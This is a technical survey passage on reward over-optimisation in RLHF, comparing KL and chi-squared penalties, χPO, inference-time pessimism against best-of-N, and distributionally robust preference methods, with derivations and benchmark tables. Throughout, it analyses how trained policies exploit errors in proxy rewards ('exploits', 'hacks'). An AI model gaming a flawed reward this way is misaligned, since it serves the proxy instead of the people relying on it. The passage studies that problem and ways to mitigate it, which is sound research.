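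For example, suppose an exploit with an error of B has a reference probability of B⁻¹·⁵. A limit of χ² ≤ 1 lets it raise the mean error by about 10 for B = 10⁴, by 100 for B = 10⁸ and by 1,000 for B = 10¹². With w ≤ 2, the rise is at most 0.01 for B = 10⁴ and shrinks as B grows.

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that the worst case over a chi-squared ball halves the exponent of a power-law tail. A tail with exponent 3 still has a finite mean after its exponent falls to 1.5, but a tail with exponent 1.5 falls to 0.75 and no longer has one. *What's in a ball?* (2015) concludes that when the reference distribution is heavy-tailed, the divergence has to be tailored to it to some extent. A designer who chooses χ² therefore assumes that the errors have finite variance, which a sample without extreme errors cannot confirm.

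### How the penalised policies differ

With a penalty instead of a fixed limit, w grows exponentially with the proxy reward under KL but only linearly under χ², as derived earlier. Huang and colleagues prove a similar contrast for a mixed penalty, β times the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. For rewards between 0 and R_max, their Proposition 4.2 bounds w by a constant times 1 + R_max/β, while a KL penalty alone guarantees only a bound of order exp(R_max/β). With R_max/β = 20, these expressions are 21 and 485 million. The KL part of the mixed penalty keeps every response possible but has little effect on w at the highest rewards, where w grows almost linearly.

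In the rare-exploit example, suppose that the exploit has a proxy reward of 1,000,000 and every other response has a proxy reward of 0. A chi-squared penalty with λ = 1 makes the exploit about 500,000 times likelier, which raises its probability to 5 × 10⁻¹³ and adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the mean error. With a KL penalty and the same λ, the policy returns the exploit almost every time. Keeping the exploit's probability at 0.1% requires λ ≈ 29,000, and at λ ≈ 24,000 the probability rises to 50%. A KL penalty strong enough to keep the exploit rare would therefore suppress any useful improvement of ordinary size.

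Huang and colleagues give an example in which the errors are small and come from missing data. The reference policy chooses response A half of the time, B and C each with probability 1/(2n), and D otherwise. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. Developers collect n comparisons, and with n = 100 there is a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in them. The developers then cannot distinguish the true reward function from one that swaps the rewards of B and C, and may end up with the wrong one.

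In that case, with n = 100 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the policy chooses C 60% of the time. Its mean true reward is 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.255. With a plain chi-squared penalty and λ = 0.05 (0.1 in Huang and colleagues' convention), the policy chooses C only 3.5% of the time, and its mean true reward is 0.48. Some of this gap comes from the choice of coefficient. With the best coefficient for each, the KL policy reaches 0.42 and the chi-squared policy 0.49, compared with 0.5 for always choosing A. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder problem in which no KL coefficient works well.

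### What the chi-squared penalty costs

A penalty that suppresses rare exploits also suppresses rare good answers. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the proxy correctly gives 1 to a solution and 0 to anything else. With λ = 0.1, a KL penalty raises the success rate to 96%, while a chi-squared penalty raises it to only 0.6%. The chi-squared policy succeeds every time only if λ falls to 0.0005. These percentages would be the same if the rare response were an exploit that the proxy also scored as 1, because w depends only on the proxy reward.

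More generally, even with a perfect proxy, the penalised policy can fall short of a better policy by up to λ times the better policy's divergence from the reference policy. For the policy that always solves the problem, χ² is 999 and KL is 6.9. Huang and colleagues' guarantee contains such a term, β times the coverage coefficient of the better policy. They can lower β as the dataset grows, because more data make the reward model more accurate. A designer with a fixed, systematically wrong proxy has no such reason to lower the penalty coefficient.

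Limiting divergence of any kind is a rough way to keep a policy where its proxy reward is accurate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that instead models which responses the reward model's training data cover. Policies trained with this method avoided over-optimisation even at large KL distances, whereas policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty over-optimised at smaller ones. This is evidence against using KL to measure how far a policy can safely move, but the comparison did not include a chi-squared penalty.

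The choice between KL and χ² matters less when training can collect new feedback as the policy changes. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse this setting in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* for a class of divergences that includes KL and the mixed penalty but not χ² alone. They regard KL as insufficiently robust, but prove that total regret, the accumulated shortfall from the best policy, grows only like log T over T rounds for every divergence in the class. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates the learner considers. They measure regret against the best policy for each penalised objective, so equal rates do not mean that the resulting policies have equal true rewards.

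With a pass-or-fail proxy, neither a KL nor a chi-squared penalty can separate good answers from hacks. On a given prompt, both multiply the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the share of hacks among accepted answers stays the same as under the reference policy. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced hacking below that share, but a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 undid the reduction and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Switching to a chi-squared penalty would not have solved the problem, because on a single prompt it has the same optimal policies at different coefficients.

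## Chi-squared methods for language models

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to language model training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, by some of the same people, leaves the model unchanged and replaces best-of-N with a more cautious rule for choosing among its responses. Both methods rely on the uncentred selection bound, in which the mean absolute error under a policy is at most √(C·ε²), where ε² is the mean squared error under the reference policy.

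### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, combines RLHF's two steps, fitting a reward model and training the policy against it. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which people prefer response y to response y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

and r is the true reward. A lead of 1 in reward wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 5 wins 99.3%.

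Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy has w proportional to exp(r/β). Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log w(y) plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. The constant cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses, so DPO can put the policy itself into the Bradley–Terry formula and choose the policy that makes the observed preferences likeliest:

maximise the sum over comparisons of log σ(β log w(y₊) − β log w(y₋))

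Here y₊ is the response the person preferred and y₋ the one they rejected. The quantity β log w(y) acts as an implicit reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model. But DPO still produces the same policy as a KL penalty would, with the same exponential growth of w.

### Adding w to the logarithm

χPO, short for chi-squared preference optimisation, replaces log w in this formula with

φ(w) = w + log w

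The new expression comes from the mixed penalty, β(χ²/2 + KL) in the convention used here. For each response, the best policy balances the reward against the penalty:

maximise w·r − β[(w − 1)²/2 + w log w] − νw

where ν is the Lagrange multiplier that keeps the mean of w at 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives r = β(w + log w) + ν. As before, ν is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels.

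The KL term is needed because a plain chi-squared penalty can give a response a probability of exactly zero. All responses below the cut-off then have w = 0, however far below it they are, so the policy no longer determines their rewards. The table shows this for four equally likely responses with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and β = 0.5.

| Penalty | w at reward 0 | w at reward 1 | w at reward 2 | w at reward 3 |
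|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 3.46 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixed | 0.06 | 0.35 | 1.16 | 2.42 |

Under the plain chi-squared penalty, the policy does not show that the second response is better than the first. With the mixed penalty, log w falls without limit as w approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability, and the difference in βφ(w) between two responses equals the difference in their rewards. Huang and colleagues show that the KL term can have any positive weight up to 1 without changing their guarantee.

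The extra w matters most for responses that training has already made much more likely. A small rise in log w raises DPO's implicit reward by β times that rise, and χPO's by β(1 + w) times that rise. When a response is ten times as likely as under the reference policy, χPO needs only one eleventh of the increase in log-probability that DPO needs to account for the same difference in reward. When w is close to zero, the two methods behave almost identically.

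χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max, for true rewards between 0 and R_max. The policy that χPO is looking for never exceeds these limits, so clipping does not exclude it. Once a pair reaches the upper limit, pushing the two responses further apart no longer improves the objective. Huang and colleagues expect this to help in practice too.

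### The guarantee term by term

Theorem 3.1 compares the policy that χPO learns with any other policy π*. Let C* be the coverage coefficient of π*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's mean true reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

√(C*·ε²) + βC* + ε²/β

with ε² = V²·exp(4R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/n

where n is the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of candidate policies and V a limit on the differences between implicit rewards. Up to a constant, ε² limits the mean squared error of these differences on pairs of responses from the reference policy.

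The term √(C*·ε²) accounts for error on the responses that π* gives, where the implicit reward can be too low. The term βC* accounts for the penalty, which keeps the learned policy from reaching π* even when the rewards are right. The remaining term, ε²/β, bounds the loss from over-optimisation.

This last term is why the guarantee does not depend on the learned policy's coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that the learned policy maximises its own implicit reward minus the mixed penalty, so its penalised score is at least that of π*. Errors in the implicit reward may inflate that score by up to √(C·ε²), where C is the learned policy's coverage coefficient, but the penalty subtracts about βC. The difference, √(C·ε²) − βC, is at most ε²/(4β) however large C is. A KL penalty cannot give such a bound, because it subtracts at most β log C, which grows more slowly than √C.

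This guarantee is called single-policy concentrability because it requires good coverage only of the comparison policy. DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered candidate policy. In the earlier missing-data example with n = 100, the coverage coefficient is 2 for the policy that always picks the common response A and 200 for the policy that always picks the rare response C. χPO's shortfall from the first policy depends on the coefficient of 2, while DPO's depends on the coefficient of 200.

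The best β depends on C*. If ε = 0.01 and C* = 25, setting β = ε/√C* = 0.002 makes each of the three terms 0.05, for a total of 0.15. A designer who does not know C* could set β = ε, which gives 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.31. When the candidate policies come from a set of reward models that includes the true reward, some value of β achieves the better rate against every comparison policy at once. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that value from data.

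### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. It also assumes that the candidate policies include the one that maximises the true reward minus the mixed penalty, and that training finds the maximum of the χPO objective. The true reward here is whatever produces the preferences, so it includes any bias that all the labellers share.

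The factor exp(4R_max) multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires for a given accuracy by 55 if R_max = 1 and by 485 million if R_max = 5. It arises because comparisons give little information about large differences in reward. A response whose reward is higher by 4 wins 98.2% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3%. Huang and colleagues note that all earlier work has a similar factor and regard it as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how the error depends on coverage than about how many comparisons a developer should collect.

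The limit V caps w at about V/β for every candidate policy. Huang and colleagues argue that excluding policies that break this cap loses nothing, because the best policy under the mixed penalty satisfies such a cap anyway. This is their reply to the possible objection that the limit assumes the conclusion. The argument does not carry over to DPO, because w can grow exponentially under a KL penalty. They also analyse a version of ordinary RLHF that subtracts a chi-squared penalty from a separately trained reward model. Its guarantee has the same three main terms but does not depend on V.

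The Bradley–Terry model rules out circular preferences, but people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no method can have a single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the policy that no other can beat has w ≤ 2 everywhere. For any method, in at least one of the two problems, some rival policy beats the policy it produces at least 53% of the time on average, however much data it has. They propose an iterative version of χPO for such preferences, but it needs a stronger coverage condition.

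A simpler remedy adds an imitation term to DPO that rewards giving high probability to the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues show that this method, DPO+SFT, needs the set of candidate rewards to be convex, a condition neural networks do not satisfy. In the harder version of the missing-data problem, the shortfall of DPO+SFT shrinks no faster than 1/log n in the number of comparisons n, whatever the coefficients, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Starting from 100 comparisons, halving the shortfall takes a total of 400 at χPO's rate and 10,000 at the 1/log n rate.

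The original version of that problem also shows a known fault of DPO: it often lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones. In the unlucky case with n = 100 and β = 0.1, the KL policy lowers the probability of A, the best response in the data, from 50% to 40%. The mixed penalty with the same β raises it from 50% to 93%.

### Summarisation experiments

The experiments in the χPO paper, first posted in July 2024, used one small model and one task. Huang and colleagues started with a Pythia-1B model that others had fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They trained it with DPO and with χPO, using the same learning rate and other shared settings. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives the win rates at the end of training, with standard errors over three runs.

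| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At DPO's standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, DPO and χPO perform almost equally. χPO does better when training goes on longer or the penalty is weaker. In the two-pass runs, DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass and then fell, while χPO's kept rising before it levelled off. However, χPO also lost about eight points when trained for four passes at β = 0.05.

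Using the same β for both methods favours χPO in the lower rows, because its penalty adds a chi-squared term to DPO's KL penalty. The χPO policies also had a much lower KL divergence from the reference policy. Comparing each method's best result removes this advantage and leaves a difference of 0.7 points, well within the noise. The experiment therefore supports the claim that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, but not that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

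Later tests on other models are less favourable to χPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also found that DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then fell sharply, on every base model it tried. Its ensemble method, PEPO, beat both χPO and DPO+SFT on every model compared. The preference data in that comparison did not come from the reference policy, so χPO's guarantee did not apply. This setting is realistic, because developers often train on comparisons of other models' responses. The gap narrowed when the responses did come from the reference policy.

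*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tested a different replacement for DPO's KL penalty on the same summarisation task, using the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It reports less over-optimisation than DPO and competitive scores on standard benchmarks. This suggests that changing the divergence can still help with a larger model, but the experiment is not a replication of χPO.

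### A limit on any selection rule

Choosing among a finished model's responses requires no further training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues consider a system that can draw responses from the reference policy, see their probabilities and score them with a fixed reward model. They treat each prompt separately and measure regret, the amount by which the system's true reward falls short of a comparison policy's. Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses to the prompt, counting both systematic errors and errors from limited data.

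No selection rule can guarantee a regret below

¼·√(C·ε²)

for a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. More precisely, for any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, Huang and colleagues can always find a true reward, a reward model and a comparison policy with coverage at most C for which the regret is at least this large. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, it is 0.125, however many responses the system draws.

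A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose two groups of responses each have a reference probability of 1/C and receive the same top score from the reward model. One group's true reward is h above that score and the other's is h below it, while all other responses are correctly given lower scores. The mean squared error ε² is then 2h²/C, so h = √(C·ε²/2). A policy that uses only the better group has coverage C, but no available information identifies that group. Choosing between the two with equal probability gives a regret of h, and favouring either one risks a larger regret.

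### Why best-of-N stops improving

The uncentred bound limits best-of-N's mean error to √(N·ε²), because its coverage coefficient is at most N. Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, its regret is at most

R_max·C/N + √(N·ε²)

once N is large enough relative to C. The first term falls with N because more candidates make it likelier that one is as good as a response from the comparison policy. That policy gives at most a fraction C/M of its probability to responses that it makes more than M times likelier. A little more than M candidates are usually enough to match the rest.

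The second term grows because best-of-N finds rarer errors as N increases. The reward model could be wrong about a kind of response that appears, on average, once in N draws. Such a response can have an error of √N·ε without raising the mean squared error above ε². If the reward model ranks it first, best-of-N returns it about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the regret grows like √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

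The table gives both terms for C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| N | C/N | √(N·ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is lowest near N = 160, at 0.19, while √(C·ε²) is 0.03. In general, the two terms balance when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). Making the reward model's typical error ten times smaller therefore reduces this bound by a factor of only 4.6.

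A better proof would not remove this slow rate, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which best-of-N has a regret of order ε^(2/3) against a well-covered policy. If N is small, the candidates contain too little information for any rule to do well, and if N is large, best-of-N exploits errors in the scores. Best-of-N cannot address these problems separately because N sets both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the scores.

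Best-of-N does better if no response is more than C_∞ times as likely under the comparison policy as under the reference policy. With N slightly above C_∞, the regret is then about √(C_∞·ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, C_∞ is no larger than C for the policy that returns only right answers. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, both equal 10. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore nearly optimal on such tasks.

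### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, in which N sets how many responses the system may draw and a separate parameter, β, sets how much it relies on the reward model. The method targets the policy that a plain chi-squared penalty would produce, with β equal to 2λ in the notation used earlier. It needs no KL term because it uses scores directly and doesn't have to recover them from a policy.

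For each prompt, the system

1. draws N responses from the reference policy and scores them;
2. finds the cut-off τ at which the weights w = max(0, (score − τ)/β) average 1 over these responses;
3. draws further responses one at a time, accepting each with probability w/M, where M = (R_max − τ)/β is the largest possible weight, and returns the first it accepts.

To find the cut-off, the system sorts the scores and first assumes that every response has a positive weight. It then drops the lowest scores one by one, recalculating the cut-off each time, until the cut-off falls between the highest dropped score and the lowest kept score. For scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β = 0.5, the successive cut-offs are 1, 1.33 and 1.5. The search stops at 1.5, which lies between the second and third scores, and the weights are (0, 0, 1, 3), as in the earlier table. If R_max = 3, then M = 3, and the system accepts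 a response with a score of 2 a third of the time and always accepts one with a score of 3.

The last step is standard rejection sampling. A response's chance of being both drawn and accepted is its reference probability times w/M, so accepted responses follow the target policy. Accepting one response takes M draws on average, and M is at most 1 + R_max/β. For a KL-penalised policy, the number of draws can grow exponentially with R_max/β.

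The reference policy produces the earlier exploit 1% of the time, and the exploit scores 1 while every other response scores 0. Best-of-N returns the exploit 15% of the time for N = 16 and almost always for N = 1,000. With β = 0.2, InferenceTimePessimism is designed to return it 6% of the time for any N.

Extra draws only improve the estimate of the cut-off and reduce the risk that the system accepts nothing. They do not change the target. Once N exceeds R_max/β by a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most a constant times

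√(C·ε²) + βC + ε²/β

the same three terms as for χPO. With β = ε/√C, this matches the lower limit up to a constant. Huang and colleagues call the method scaling-monotonic, but this does not mean that results never get worse as N grows. If the method does better than the bound at a small N, its performance can still decline, though not past the guaranteed level. That level may be poor if β is badly chosen, and the best β again depends on quantities that designers do not know.

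The better guarantee requires more computation. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.003, which requires at least 300 draws, compared with 100 to 200 for best-of-N with the best choice of N. Huang and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about 1/ε draws, every method has regret of order 1/N on some problem. So when C is small, no other method can achieve the optimal regret with far fewer draws.

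### Results on mathematics and science questions

In March 2025, Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with Best-of-N on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and simulated both methods on repeated samples of these. Both methods had a budget of N = 8,192 responses, and InferenceTimePessimism used the best β for each combination of task, model and reward model.

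The table shows GSM8K results for four reference policies and four reward models, ordered from smallest to largest. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-N.

| Reference policy | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
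| Phi-3-Small (7B) | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N made every policy less accurate than it was without selection, and InferenceTimePessimism avoided this loss. With ArmoRM, best-of-N had a higher average than InferenceTimePessimism for all four policies. Its lead for Mistral-7B was more than ten points, with standard errors of about 1.8 on each figure, so pessimism did reduce accuracy there.

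The other tasks show a similar but noisier pattern. On MATH with Mistral-7B, InferenceTimePessimism gained 10.3% with OASST, while best-of-N lost 20.1%. With ArmoRM, they gained 91.4% and 102.1% respectively. On MMLU, the standard errors were mostly between 5 and 10 points, too large to separate the methods in most cases. For Llama-3-3B with OASST, both methods gained 16.8%. A test on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, was also too noisy to show a difference.

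Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of Gemma-2-2B's correct and incorrect answers to one GSM8K question, and the plot may explain why best-of-N did well with ArmoRM. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so best-of-N would always succeed on this question with enough candidates. A pessimistic method, which discounts high scores, loses accuracy in such a case and helps only when the reward model's highest scores are unreliable.

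The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism because it reports results for the best β but fixes N at a value large enough for best-of-N to over-optimise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods perform similarly when N is well chosen. They attribute this to the tasks being graded only as right or wrong, a setting where their theory predicts best-of-N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grading, such as judging whole proofs, but leave testing this to future work.

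The results matched the prediction about extra computation more closely. As N grew, InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy was essentially monotonic across the main tasks, while best-of-N's often rose and then fell with the weaker reward models. Small values of β produced a slight dip, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a shortcut in their experiments that used best-of-N whenever the system accepted no response. They also found that avoiding over-optimisation entirely usually required tuning β. A developer therefore still needs some measure of true quality to choose β, as with N, but the results of a poor choice do not get steadily worse as the computing budget grows.

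## Robustness over training data and reward models

χPO and InferenceTimePessimism both limit how far a policy moves from the reference policy. Other RLHF proposals apply DRO to what goes into training: the preference labels, the response pairs, segments of the sampled responses, or the rewards. The adversary can change only the chosen part, and this determines which reward errors the method covers.

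### Preference labels

DPO normally treats a recorded preference as certain. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume instead that developers have an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first response of a pair to the second. The estimate might come from several annotators' votes or from a language model acting as a judge. In their method, DPO-PRO, the adversary may replace q by any p with

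χ² = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

but cannot change the prompts or the responses. Since a label has only two values, the worst case is

p = q ± √(ρ·q(1 − q)), cut off at 0 and 1

with the sign that contradicts the policy's current preference. The square root is √ρ times the standard deviation of the label.

The DPO losses for the two possible labels differ by exactly the margin m, the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. DPO-PRO therefore adds a penalty of √(ρ·q(1 − q))·|m| to the DPO loss, as long as p stays between 0 and 1. The extra computation is negligible. For q = 0.8, the best margin under DPO is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Under DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1, the worst-case p is 0.67 and the best margin falls to 0.72. At the same ρ, the best margin is zero if q is between 0.35 and 0.65, so the policy learns no preference between the two responses.

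The penalty disappears when q is 0 or 1, so on a dataset with one yes-or-no label per pair, DPO-PRO is the same as DPO unless developers first soften the labels. DPO-PRO also gives little protection against confident mistakes. Suppose a judge is 99% sure that people prefer the longer of two answers, but only 30% do. The true probability is in the ambiguity set only if ρ exceeds 48.

Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO is more robust to noisy labels than other DPO variants. They created the noise by mixing each preference probability with the probability of the opposite preference, so a 20% mix turns 0.99 into 0.79. This makes the labels less certain, and the penalty acts on uncertain labels. A mix below 50% also never reverses a preference. Labels from a confidently biased judge would be a harder test.

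### Response pairs

Several methods let the adversary change the whole dataset, so that the policy also suits users whose requests or preferences differ from those in the data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses KL and Wasserstein ambiguity sets. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, so the adversary can alter examples as well as reweight them. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Kim and colleagues object that such sets let the adversary emphasise very unlikely prompts and responses, which may slow improvement on ordinary ones.

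Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, include a chi-squared version. They build on REBEL, an algorithm that draws two responses from the current policy and fits the change in their log-probabilities to the difference in their proxy rewards. The loss on a pair is

ℓ = ( [log w(y₁) − log w(y₂)]/η − [R̃(y₁) − R̃(y₂)] )²

where w is measured from the current policy and η sets the step size. The adversary reweights the pairs in a batch, subject to χ² ≤ δ. For any number u, the worst-case mean loss is at most

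u + √( (1 + δ) · mean of max(0, ℓ − u)² )

by Cauchy–Schwarz, since the mean of w² is at most 1 + δ. The best u gives the worst case exactly, and an algorithm can find it by sorting the losses. Sahu and Wells print the factor as 2δ instead of 1 + δ. With that factor, the expression has no minimum when δ is below ½, and for larger δ it describes a ball of radius 2δ − 1.

The adversary puts more weight on the pairs that the policy fits worst. Some of these may be unusual requests, but the reward model may be badly wrong on others. If one pair in 100 has a loss of 100 because its reward is wrong and the rest have a loss of 1, then δ = 0.1 gives that pair about four times its original weight, so the method trains harder on the error.

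Their guarantees bound the distance between the parameters fitted to n pairs and those that minimise the same worst-case loss on unlimited data. For linear rewards and log-linear policies with d parameters, the squared distance shrinks like √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors. They prove a faster rate of d/n for KL and Wasserstein sets and conjecture that it also holds for chi-squared. The theory assumes that the noise in the reward differences averages zero, which is false if the reward model always overrates long answers.

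In one experiment, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2 on a reward that weighted a classifier's "anger" score at 10% and its "fear" score at 90%, then tested it on every mix of the two. DPO and REBEL did steadily worse as the test mix moved away from the training mix. The chi-squared version was the most stable of all the methods. The theory does not fully explain this result. Reweighting a batch leaves each pair's recorded reward difference unchanged, so no distribution in the chi-squared ball turns a 10:90 mix into a 50:50 one.

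*TPO* (2026) combines three ambiguity sets, over labels, prompts and group weights. Its Wasserstein set for labels keeps the optimal margin finite, whereas plain DPO can increase it without limit. The response pairs stay fixed, so none of the three sets covers an exploit that is absent from those pairs.

### Spans of a response

In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) let the adversary reweight parts of responses. They start from Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which scores each token as well as the finished response. A token's score depends on how much more likely it is under a DPO-trained model than under the reference policy. RTO trains the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

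Their method, DRTO, cuts each response at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 5%, because these often mark the start of a new reasoning step. A span has at least 16 tokens, and a response has at most eight spans. The loss L of a span is the mean PPO loss of its tokens. Every response has the same total weight, divided equally among its spans. The adversary may choose any reweighting with χ² ≤ ρ, and the policy minimises the resulting upper bound,

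mean of L + √ρ · (standard deviation of L)

plus a small constant under the root for numerical stability. They set ρ = 0.1, so the bound is exact if no span's loss is more than 3.16 standard deviations below the mean.

At the start of an update, a token's PPO loss is minus its advantage, which estimates how much better the token is than the policy's average choice. A span two standard deviations worse than average therefore has a weight of 1.63, and one two standard deviations better has a weight of 0.37. High-scoring spans get less weight whether they are overrated or deserve their scores. The adversary cannot change the scores, so the policy still learns to produce overrated spans, but more slowly. DRTO therefore protects against a change in the mix of easy and hard passages but doesn't protect against a wrong reward.

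The table gives accuracy in per cent. SFT is plain supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The first five rows are for Llama3-8B, trained on mathematics, and the last three for Qwen3-8B, trained on programming.

| Benchmark | SFT | RTO | DRTO, chi-squared | DRTO, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.4 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | 64.8 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 63.6 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
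| MATH-500 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 24.8 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval | 84.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| MBPP | 69.4 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.5 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

The chi-squared version of DRTO beat RTO on all eight benchmarks but trailed SFT on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. RTO had made the model worse than SFT on both, so DRTO mostly recovered what RTO lost. When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K's own training problems, the chi-squared version scored 79.8% and RTO 80.2%. The chi-squared version took 11 hours 36 minutes to train, 16% longer than RTO's 10 hours. Two recent alternatives, DAPO and FlowRL, took 36 and 49 hours.

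These figures come from one training run per method. In the mathematics runs, DRTO also used half of RTO's initial KL coefficient and collected twice as many responses per round, so the loss wasn't the only difference. A comparison within DRTO isolates the effect of the spans better. Reweighting whole responses instead of spans lowered the chi-squared version's MATH-500 score from 22.4% to 18.6%, close to RTO's 18.0%. None of the benchmarks tracks proxy and true reward during training, so they don't show whether DRTO delays over-optimisation.

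### Uncertain rewards

A reward model normally gives each response a single score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the score with a distribution p over the response's possible rewards r, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The adversary picks another distribution Q and pays β per unit of KL divergence from p:

robust reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) }

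To solve this, let Q* be p reweighted in proportion to exp(−r/β). Writing out the logarithms gives

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) = β·KL(Q‖Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The first term on the right is zero for Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so

robust reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the mean of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the robust reward is μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use this robust reward instead of the proxy reward in ordinary RLHF. They set β equal to the coefficient of the policy's own KL penalty, but acknowledge that the two could differ.

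With a chi-squared ball of radius ρ around p, the selection bound gives a robust reward of μ − √ρ·σ. This version penalises the standard deviation and the other the variance because one adversary has a fixed limit and the other pays a price. By the same bound, lowering the mean reward by m requires a chi-squared divergence of at least m²/σ². At a price of λ, the adversary therefore maximises m − λm²/σ², for a net reduction of σ²/(4λ). Either divergence can be used either way:

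| Divergence | Price per unit | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| KL | μ − σ²/(2β) | μ − √(2K)·σ, for KL ≤ K |
| Chi-squared | μ − σ²/(4λ) | μ − √ρ·σ, for χ² ≤ ρ |

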